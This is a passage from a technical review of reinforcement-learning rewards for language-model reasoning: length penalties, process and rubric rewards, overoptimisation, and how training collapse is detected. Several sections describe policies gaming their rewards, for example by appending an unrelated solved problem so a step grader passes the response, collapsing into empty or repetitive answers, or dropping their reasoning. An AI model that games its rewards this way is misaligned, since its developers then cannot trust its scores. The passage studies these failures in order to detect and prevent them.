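Lee and colleagues agree with the DLER team that GRPO's normalisation can turn a small or rare difference in reward into a large update. Both remedies remove the influence of length when every answer to a question is wrong. ACOER gives all the answers the same reward, and DLER discards the group.

But neither team tested the other's explanation. Lee and colleagues used the same optimiser throughout. The DLER team did not report a run with a per-token penalty on wrong answers. The plain cut-off, L1-Max and LASER all give a wrong answer the same reward regardless of its length.

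*GDPO*, a later paper by the DLER team (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a joint test. GDPO normalises the correctness and length rewards separately within each group, adds the results and then normalises over the batch. Given two answers, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether one is both correct and short and the other is neither, or they differ only in length. GDPO gives the better answer twice as large an advantage in the first case as in the second.

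The team trained the 7B model with each method. They gave a length reward of 1 either to every answer within 4,000 tokens or only to the correct ones. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the percentage of answers over the limit in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were over the limit.

| Who can earn the length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
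| Correct answers only | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |

Restricting the reward to correct answers and normalising separately each raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The restriction also let many more answers exceed the length limit, so part of its gain may come from longer reasoning. Separate normalisation is the clearer improvement because it raised accuracy and reduced the number of overlong answers in both rows. On MATH, all four scores were within a point of each other.

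These runs already used DAPO's higher clipping limit and discarded tied groups, so those two fixes alone did not prevent the loss of accuracy under GRPO. But changing the normalisation can also cause problems. When the team simply removed the division by the standard deviation in a separate tool-calling task, the 1.5B model never learned the required output format (0% of its answers used it).

The experiment can't show what causes collapse into short answers, because its length reward is a threshold and none of the four models had collapsed. In the corresponding GRPO run with a 1.5B model, training accuracy declined after about 400 steps, but the longest answers got longer.

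Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, come closer to testing the penalty that Lee and colleagues blame. One of their rewards, ALP, penalises every token in both right and wrong answers, and does so more heavily on questions the policy often solves. They trained three models with an optimiser based on DAPO, including the Qwen3-1.7B that Lee and colleagues used. Accuracy peaked at intermediate lengths, and they report no collapse. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run with a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

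This is some evidence that a better optimiser can prevent collapse even when the length penalty applies to wrong answers. But the Qwen3-1.7B runs lasted only 180 steps and the longest of the other runs lasted 480, while the collapses in Lee and colleagues' main comparison became visible between steps 600 and 1,000.

A decisive experiment would train Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with each of three rewards, which penalise length in correct answers only, in wrong answers only, or in both. Each reward would need one run under GRPO and another under DLER's optimiser, with the same rule for averaging over tokens. The filter that removes groups of answers with tied rewards would have to compare correctness alone, because a per-token penalty gives almost every answer a different total reward.

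If the length penalty on wrong answers causes the collapse, the two rewards that include it should collapse under both optimisers. If the optimiser causes it, all three rewards should be stable under DLER's optimiser, and the reward that penalises only correct answers should often collapse under GRPO. Each combination of reward and optimiser would need at least five runs, because a reward that collapses half the time would still collapse in all five about 3% of the time. At the 48 GPU-hours per run that Lee and colleagues report, the 30 runs would take about 1,440 GPU-hours, a little under three times what their 11 configurations used.

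## How exploitation develops over a training run and how it is detected

A run that ends badly can look healthy for a long time. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison of length rewards, all five runs were within 3 points of their starting accuracy at step 200, but four had lost more than 20 points by step 1,000. Runs with process rewards often follow the same pattern, sometimes much faster.

### The overoptimisation curve

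The classic measurements of this rise and fall come from models trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model so that they could measure the true reward easily. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against those with PPO, and tracked the policy's scores under both the smaller models and the large one.

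They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, the same quantity that a KL penalty restrains. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The smaller reward model's own score kept rising.

The slope of this curve is zero when $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, true reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d is 12.2. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run followed both patterns exactly and reached its peak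 after 1,000 steps, it would lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. A KL penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

True reward may fall instead of levelling off because the policy finds text on which the reward model is systematically wrong. Well-behaved random noise in the measured reward can't explain the decline, since optimising true reward plus such noise would waste effort on the noise but never lower true reward.

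The curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and reports that correcting for length didn't eliminate the decline. But developers can't use the curve to predict when a new PRM will fail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The 2022 experiments also didn't involve step scores or length penalties, and some reasoning runs fail far more abruptly than a smooth curve would suggest.

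### Why real gains often come first

Early in a run, the same changes in a model's behavior often raise both the measured reward and accuracy. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) saw this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. They added a process reward, in which a language model judged each turn, to the outcome reward. At first the model used its tools better and inspected more of the footage. Later it reasoned excessively and repeated tool calls. After about update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

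After the model has made the easy gains, more groups of sampled answers tie on correctness, so the added reward determines more of the updates. At the same time, the text that a frozen grader scores becomes less and less like the grader's training data.

An exploit can spread very quickly once it is common enough for training to reinforce it often. PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step, samples 512 answers per training step. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers occurs about once every 20 steps, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. At a frequency of 1%, it occurs about five times per step.

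A simplified model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the policy uses an exploit with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. In large groups, group normalisation changes the log-odds of the exploit in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The growth in p per step is therefore proportional to

$$[\,p(1-p)\,]^{3/2}$$

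This is about 4,000 times as large at p = 50% as at p = 0.1%. In small groups, the early growth is even slower. Real policies are more complicated, because training on one kind of answer also changes the probabilities of others. But the model explains how an exploit can stay almost invisible for hundreds of steps and then take over within a few steps.

### From first signs to collapse in five steps

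Cheng and colleagues recorded such a takeover while training Qwen2.5-7B with PURE. They used known answers for a tenth of the problems and doubled the process rewards. They tracked the share of answers cut off at the length limit and a repetition score, which measures repeated text by comparing every suffix of an answer with every other. They classed answers scoring above 0.2 as highly repetitive.

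Before step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm. The first correct answers that were cut off or highly repetitive appeared at step 361, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each training step updated the model once, so this change took about five updates. Length and repetition kept rising in both correct and wrong answers until step 380.

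Cheng and colleagues conclude that long, repetitive answers marked correct caused the collapse, because rewarding them reinforced the repetition. The timing supports this, but giving these answers a reward of 0 instead of 1 didn't help much. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition score can't detect. That may be right, but the repetition could also have been a symptom of some other instability, and this was a single run.

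### Reasoning can shrink without a length penalty

Shrinking answers are weaker evidence of what went wrong, because they also appear in runs whose published reward has no term that favours brevity.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and formatting could add or subtract up to 1 more. Near step 24,000, answers suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. The output then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, containing only a prediction in the required format and no reasoning, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

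On this task, dropping the reasoning does not seem to have lowered the model's score. The model that dropped it scored 72.7% on the test set, compared with 71.4% for one that first learned from examples of reasoning and kept its reasoning coherent. A model trained to give the label directly scored 77.1%. When Mule and colleagues penalised answers of under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the model repeated three or four sentences before its prediction.

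Dong, Gupta and colleagues at Netflix and Meta (2026) found similar shrinkage on moderation tasks, where the final answer is also a single label. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for the right label, and response length dropped steeply after about 70 steps. On one task it fell from about 300 tokens to 170, while macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts both labels equally, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. The untrained model scored 0.748 without reasoning, so training had removed almost all the benefit of reasoning.

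Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to under 50 during training with a reward for accuracy. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Rewarding length can repair the damage or make it much worse. When Dong and colleagues rewarded every extra token, answers reached the 8,192-token limit and macro-F1 dropped to 0.210. When they rewarded length only in correct answers and only up to a target, answers averaged about 980 tokens and macro-F1 reached 0.851.

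Reasoning can shrink without a length penalty for several reasons. A policy that can guess a label well enough gains little from working it out. Training data also affects length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose answers collapsed in length on one dataset but grew when the team added harder mathematics problems, with the same algorithm. A maximum length can also act as a hidden penalty, as *PAEC* (2026) acknowledges of its 3,072-token limit. Mule and colleagues used a limit of 3,600 tokens. A developer who sees answers shrink under a length penalty therefore needs a matching run without it before attributing the change to the penalty.

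The opposite can happen with a process reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports that answers grew uncontrollably under a rubric reward without a length penalty, and that adding the penalty kept their length stable.

### How soon exploitation appears

Some exploits become dominant almost immediately. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a policy trained with a supervised PRM collapsed into empty answers around iteration 30, with a sharp drop in length and a jump in KL divergence. With an unsupervised PRM, hacking appeared much later and took the form of one-step answers. In *ScalePRM*, policies trained on verdicts from step-checking graders reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 steps. They attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that they could solve, and the grader passed the whole response. A grader that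 judged only outcomes was not exploited until about step 400.

In one of the slower cases, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that collapsed at step 1,302. The team doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The second collapse makes the old limit an unlikely cause, but it doesn't by itself prove the paper's conclusion that the reward was to blame.

| Run | What went wrong | Step |
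|---|---|---|
| PURE's model and data, summed step scores | Accuracy collapsed | 25 |
| Supervised PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Empty answers | About 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed process weight | Outcome reward fell | After 30 |
| *ScalePRM*, step-checking graders | Unrelated solved problems | 50–100 |
| Dong and colleagues, label reward only | Reasoning shrank | About 70 |
| PURE, no known answers | Empty or irrelevant replies | 270 |
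| PURE, doubled process rewards | Repetition | 361–365 |
| *ScalePRM*, outcome grader | Sudden collapse | About 400 |
| Lee and colleagues, length rewards | Short answers, lower accuracy | 600–1,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, rubric judge alone | Long answers, lower accuracy | After 600 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Collapse | 1,302 |
| Mule and colleagues | Nine-token answers | About 24,000 |

Five of these twelve failures began within about 100 steps, so exploitation can start early in a run. The table can't show how common early and late failures are, because short runs can't reveal late failures and researchers may not publish every failed run.

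Steps are also a poor unit for comparison because the number of answers sampled per step varies between runs. Mule and colleagues list a batch size of 1 and groups of 4. If each step used one question, 24,000 steps produced 96,000 answers. PURE samples that many in about 190 steps. *SimHack* (2026) shows that changing the order of the training questions, the number of rollouts or the learning rate can greatly shift when hacking starts, even for the same starting model. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily start hacking sooner during training.

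### What to watch

The most direct check compares the measured reward with accuracy on problems held out from training. In the run from *What Broke & Why*, held-out accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000, while the training score stayed near 0.50. This drop gave at least 300 steps' warning of the visible collapse. The process reward, outcome reward and length term need separate curves, because a rising total can hide a fall in one of them.

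Average length can be similarly misleading. In PURE's run with doubled process rewards, the useful warning was a change in the correct answers, which an average over all answers would have obscured. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who developed DLER, found that answers stayed much shorter on questions that all 16 rollouts solved than on questions where all 16 earned no reward. As more questions move into the solved group, the overall average can fall even if the answers to each question stay the same length. It is better to plot length separately for right and wrong answers, on a fixed set of questions.

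A rise or fall in the number of steps is a warning sign, since some policies have split their work into tiny steps and others have stopped writing separate steps. Repetition scores and the share of answers cut off at the length limit can reveal a policy that no longer ends its answers properly. A falling cut-off rate is harder to interpret, since the policy may have become more concise or may be giving up sooner.

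Low entropy in the policy's token choices is a warning but not proof of failure. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two rewards for finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When the reward depended only on the answer, length and entropy fell together. Adding a format reward preserved both, but accuracy ended up similar. Nearly every answer under the format reward contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code to get its result, so long, varied answers can consist mostly of text that plays no part in solving the problem.

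The larger the share of groups whose responses all receive the same correctness score, the more an added reward can steer the updates, and the more closely that reward needs to be monitored.

Detecting exploitation also requires reading the answers. The most informative ones have a high process score and a wrong final answer, because a trick such as appending a problem is easy to spot in them. For length penalties, comparing answers to the same question from early and late in training helps show whether the policy has dropped repetition or the checks that caught its mistakes.

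### A numerical rule for collapse

A workable rule is to declare a collapse when accuracy on at least 500 held-out problems is 10 points or more below its earlier best at two evaluations in a row. If the best score was below 40%, a better threshold is a loss of a quarter of that score. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 10-point drop is very unlikely to be noise.

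This rule flags four of Lee and colleagues' five runs when applied to their MATH-500 scores, with onsets at steps 600, 800, 800 and 1,000. It doesn't flag the fifth, which lost only about 4 points on MATH-500 but 22 on the harder OlympiadBench. Developers should therefore apply the rule to a hard test as well as an easy one.

The rule would also miss a run like Mule and colleagues', where the reasoning disappeared but accuracy held up. A separate alarm could catch this, for example one that goes off when the median length of correct answers changes by more than a third within 100 steps. A length penalty may be meant to cause such a change, so someone should read the answers before concluding that the model is exploiting the reward.

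*SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack the reward. This definition is useful for comparing runs when a program can recognise the exploit. An alarm set at that threshold would come too late, because in the simple model above an exploit spreads fastest when half the rollouts use it. PURE's sudden collapse suggests checking for known exploits at every step and pausing the run when they make up even 1% of correct answers.

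### How reporting the best checkpoint hides failure

In the PRM-only run that Cheng and colleagues trained with the minimum rule, the model began hacking the reward at step 270 of a scheduled 500. The run's best checkpoint still did about as well as the best one trained only on checked answers. Even if both scores are accurate, they don't show that one reward had stopped working.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% throughout a run, and a developer tests ten checkpoints on 40 questions each. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 72%. Scores from one run on the same questions are correlated, so the real overestimate would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of checkpoints.

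*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) shows how comparing only the best checkpoints can make different rewards look alike. The team trained agents on Linux security exercises with four rewards, some of which included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. The best checkpoints all scored between 87% and 90%. By step 1,000, success on held-out exercises had fallen for every reward, although training success stayed high. In both comparisons, final scores were 8 points lower with the round bonus than without it (75% versus 83%, and 79% versus 87%). With 100 test runs per checkpoint, either difference alone could be noise, but together they are moderate evidence that the bonus did harm that wasn't visible in the best checkpoints' scores.

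Stopping early hides failure more completely. If Lee and colleagues had stopped at step 200, every reward they compared would have looked safe. Early stopping is still a sensible way to get a good model if the developer chooses the checkpoint using different problems from those in the final test. Anyone judging the reward itself also needs the final score, the planned length of the run and the step at which accuracy peaked.

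### Changing course during the run

Zhao and colleagues tested removing the process reward once it had provided its early benefits. They kept its weight at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on the outcome reward alone until update 50. At the final checkpoint, the average score over 81 editing tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcome rewards throughout and 0.284 before training. With a fixed process weight, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone on three of the four types of task.

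Lowering the weight works gradually here because the algorithm normalises the two advantages separately before adding them, so the weight doesn't cancel out in tied groups.

Almost 90% of the improvement over outcome rewards came from one type of task, adding sound and transitions to a rough cut, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. That score came entirely from the same language model that had supplied the outcome reward in training, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. The timing may also need to change for other tasks, and a developer would need either a trial run or a signal during training, such as the outcome reward starting to fall, to set it.

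The audio-reasoning method changes its grading criteria instead. At every step, a language model compares eight answers to the same question and proposes new criteria based on their differences. The algorithm drops any criterion that all eight pass or all eight fail, since it can't affect the advantage. With a length penalty included, the trained model scored 65.9% on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding, up from 60.6%. Changing the criteria should make it harder to keep exploiting one weakness in the rubric, but the same language model writes and applies them all, so a weakness in its judgement could persist.

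In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train briefly on clean examples, record the main directions in which the model's parameters change, and then allow reinforcement learning to move the parameters only in those directions. In a mathematics task with a planted loophole, true reward under ordinary training reached 0.505, then fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. With the restriction, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53. They did not test the method with a PRM or a length penalty, where the exploit may lie in much the same directions as the real improvement.

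## When these rewards improve reasoning and when they degrade it

A training run can avoid collapse and raise accuracy without making the model better at reasoning. The extra correct answers may come from recall, lucky guesses, or simply longer outputs. Evaluating a process reward or a length penalty therefore requires more than one metric.

### What would count as better reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a reward improves reasoning is to check the reasoning behind correct answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but a quarter of those answers rest on faulty reasoning. Its accuracy is 45% if only soundly reasoned answers count. A reward that reduced the faulty share from a quarter to a tenth would raise that figure to 54%, even if ordinary accuracy stayed at 60%.

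Better reasoning should also help on problems that are harder than the training problems or different in kind. A policy that improves only on questions like those it trained on may have just learned techniques that usually work on them.

It also helps to give the model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. For a question that the policy solves with probability p, it is

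$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can raise the score for a single attempt while lowering pass@k. Suppose one policy always solves question A and never solves question B, while another solves A half the time and B 30% of the time. The first policy scores higher with one attempt per question, 50% to 40%, but lower with eight, 50% to 97%.

With enough attempts, though, lucky guesses can raise pass@k. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. At that scale, pass@k is uninformative unless someone also checks the working.

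To test a length penalty, a developer can measure accuracy at several token limits. A good penalty improves accuracy under a tight limit and doesn't lower it under a generous one. A developer who tests only at the limit used in training can't tell whether the model has lost the ability to benefit from more tokens.

Even a clear gain on these tests may not come from the reward. Pan and colleagues point out that the algorithm, data and sampling method also affect results. Experiments that change only the reward are the best evidence of its effect, but there are few of them.

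### Process feedback on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind studied whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and had people check 200 correct solutions from each. In one solution, the model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

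The headline result is that faulty working among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with PaLM, a much larger Google model that had seen only a few worked examples. The 3.4% comes from a DeepMind model trained with a reward model that had learned from final answers alone, so the drop is not the effect of process feedback.

Comparisons among DeepMind's own models are more informative. In the table, "answer training" means sampling many solutions, keeping those with the right final answer and training the model to imitate them. Each model generated 96 answers per question, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

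| Training | Selection | Correct answers with faulty working (%) | Wrong final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer training | Vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Imitation, then answer training | Vote | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Answer training | Outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Imitation, then answer training | Outcome reward model | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Imitation, then training on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
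| Imitation, then training on a PRM | PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

When answers were selected by vote, models trained to imitate human solutions were about as accurate as models trained on final answers, but produced far less faulty reasoning. This supports teaching models the steps. However, imitation isn't a process reward, and it provides hundreds of tokens of guidance per question, while a final answer provides only a few.

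Once the model had imitated human solutions and a reward model selected its answers, the training reward made no clear difference to how often the working was faulty. The rates for the three rewards were 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points from 200 solutions. When the model instead gave a single answer using its most likely tokens, it got 34.4% of questions wrong after training on the PRM, 35.0% after training on answer correctness, and 31.2% after training on the outcome reward model.

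A reward model reduced faulty steps even though it was trained on final answers. Its predictions about individual steps matched human labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

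None of the methods had a clear advantage on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of feedback.

### Rubric rewards and sound derivations

The best controlled test of whether a process reward makes reasoning sounder comes from Mang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with PPO, for 200 steps on about 9,000 math problems, changing only the reward. One run rewarded correct final answers, and the other used a rubric judge's score as the entire reward.

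The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce scores from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini first wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, then scored sample solutions. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and give points for specific actions, such as citing the theorem that links the calculations to the conclusion.

With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the rubric-trained policy found at least one correct and sound solution for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the outcome-trained policy. The rubric-trained policy was also ahead on the three other mathematics benchmarks at every number of attempts, and its lead in sound solutions grew with more attempts. Both policies had been trained, so part of the lead could be due to outcome training losing abilities that the rubric reward preserved.

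The kinds of fault in correct answers changed too:

| Fault in a correct answer | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| The result appears without a derivation (a miracle step) | 175 | 50 |
| The solution ignores conditions that an operation requires | 232 | 113 |
| The solution relies on an unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| The solution contains an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

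Harmless errors became more common because more complete working leaves more room for small mistakes, as one problem shows. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The outcome-trained policy undid only two rounds but miscounted them as six. Its answer was right only because any two rounds return a point to where it was. The rubric-trained policy used this fact to derive the answer properly, but then made an arithmetic slip in an unnecessary check at the end.

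These results call for some caution because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and graded the final solutions. A comparison with human graders reduces this concern, since Gemini's grades closely matched theirs (an F1 score of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained policy.

The rubric-trained policy also wrote longer answers, so it used more tokens for the same number of attempts. Mang and colleagues argue that the extra length wasn't padding, because longer answers were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But if the policy were padding, longer answers would earn higher rubric scores without being sounder. The correlation between length and rubric score within each problem would be a better test.

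The length of the run worries me more than either of these points alone would suggest, because the judge can be exploited.

Of the answers the judge gave full marks, 17.6% still reached the right result through faulty reasoning. Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on a rubric judge's score alone, and it collapsed only after step 600, so we can't tell from a 200-step run whether the gains would last that long.

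### Correct answers by the wrong method

A solution can avoid errors and still skip the reasoning a question was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct solution as a shortcut if the model searches for, guesses or recalls the result at the essential step instead of deriving it. In one example, a physics question asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification.

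Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Counting only correct answers reached without a shortcut lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on the two harder sets from 48.1% to 38.0% and Kimi-K3's from 46.9% to 41.7%, which put Kimi-K3 ahead.

These rates are rough. The detector, a vote among language models, was tested on 300 solutions labeled by experts. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they judged free of shortcuts. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the detector's misses outnumbered its false alarms. The rates may not be lower bounds for models that seldom take shortcuts, where false alarms could outnumber misses.

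The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In another example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model used a search instead of the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes proves the answer, which is enough for anyone who wants the factors.

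The distinction matters for PRMs because a correct search contains no wrong steps. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct solutions, it flagged 85% of the shortcuts but also 53% of the genuine derivations, often for small mistakes. Training on its output would penalise many of the solutions a developer wants to encourage.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome-only training encourages shortcuts. If giving up and answering wrongly both receive no reward, any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than giving up. They ran no training experiment to test this, and the other evidence is mixed. Mang and colleagues' comparison supports the idea that the choice of reward matters. But in the DeepMind experiments, adding answer-based training after imitation learning changed the rate of faulty reasoning only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change within the noise.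 In Ye and colleagues' experiments with PROF, flawed reasoning seemed to become less common during outcome-only training.

Comparing successive commercial models doesn't settle the question either, because too much changes between versions to attribute differences in the shortcut rate to the reward. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. I read the controlled evidence as suggesting that outcome rewards mostly leave existing shortcuts in place.

 

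A developer can discourage guessing without using a process reward, by scoring wrong answers below abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Ren and colleagues tested a related idea with prompts that forbade shortcuts and allowed models to abstain. Under the strictest prompt, the models abstained on 22.5% of questions, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy counting only correct answers reached without shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, but the prompt also suppressed some valid solutions.

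### What laboratories report about length

Large laboratories use length penalties on models far bigger than those in the controlled experiments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for correct answers, a length penalty and a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. DeepSeek also trained a variant called Speciale with a weaker length penalty. The table shows each model's accuracy, with average output tokens in brackets. The last column gives the net reduction in errors from V3.2 to Speciale, as a share of V3.2's errors.

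| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speciale | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) | 89% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) | 42% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) | 32% |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.3 (27,000) | 84.5 (45,000) | 29% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) | 19% |
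| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) | 7% |

DeepSeek attributes at least part of V3.2's lower scores to the length constraint, which it kept to reduce cost and waiting time. The pattern is plausible because longer reasoning should help most in competition mathematics, where a model can find and fix its own mistakes, and least on questions where it lacks the necessary knowledge.

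But this isn't a controlled comparison. Speciale trained only on reasoning data, and DeepSeek also gave it the proof problems and the proof-grading reward from DeepSeekMath-V2, so any of these changes could have raised its scores. This level of accuracy also doesn't always require so much text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on IMOAnswerBench with 18,000 tokens, close to Speciale's 84.5% with 45,000.

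Smaller experiments don't show a consistent loss on hard questions. ACOER's apparent loss on the hardest level of MATH-500 may have been noise, and the linear penalty that Peng and colleagues tested reduced performance on easy questions instead. Which questions are affected seems to depend on the design of the penalty as well as on how much reasoning the questions need.

The laboratories' algorithms may also weaken the effect of their length penalties. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO and the algorithm behind Kimi K2.5, a later model from Moonshot AI, do not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so a small length penalty stays small even when every answer in the group is correct.

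### Brevity learned at one budget

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often can't make good use of larger ones. They keep cutting their reasoning short on complex problems even when they have tokens to spare. A test at the training budget would miss this effect of length penalties, which the paper calls "length-overfitting" but gives no figures for.

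Its remedy, Toggle, switches between two phases every m training iterations. In the budgeted phase, an answer of length L with outcome reward r earns

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the group's accuracy is below } \lambda \text{ or } L \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where b is the budget for that question and λ is a threshold. In the other phase, the answer earns r at any length up to the maximum.

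Suppose the accuracy threshold is 50% and the budget is 5,000 tokens. If three of eight answers are correct, the budget doesn't apply, and a correct answer of 7,000 tokens earns full reward. If six of eight are correct, the same answer earns nothing until the next unbudgeted phase.

In the unbudgeted phase, if every answer in a group is correct, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for lengthening its answers to easy questions again. On harder questions, a long correct answer can still earn a positive advantage, which should preserve the ability to use more tokens. Moonshot sets the budget once, at a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers, so it can't keep shrinking as answers get shorter.

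On Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, the reduction carried over to other subjects, with shorter answers and slightly lower accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

These results compare a model before and after Toggle, so they don't show that alternating the phases protected accuracy. A fixed budget with the same exemption for hard questions might have worked equally well. To find out, Moonshot would need to train one model with each method and compare their accuracy at several token limits.

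### Several short attempts or one long one

Shorter answers allow more attempts within the same token budget. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the attempts fail and whether there is a way to identify a correct one.

Suppose one long attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a short attempt is a third as long and succeeds 45% of the time. If failures are independent and a program can check answers, at least one of three short attempts succeeds 83% of the time. But if the model always solves the same 45% of problems and never solves the rest, three short attempts still solve only 45%.

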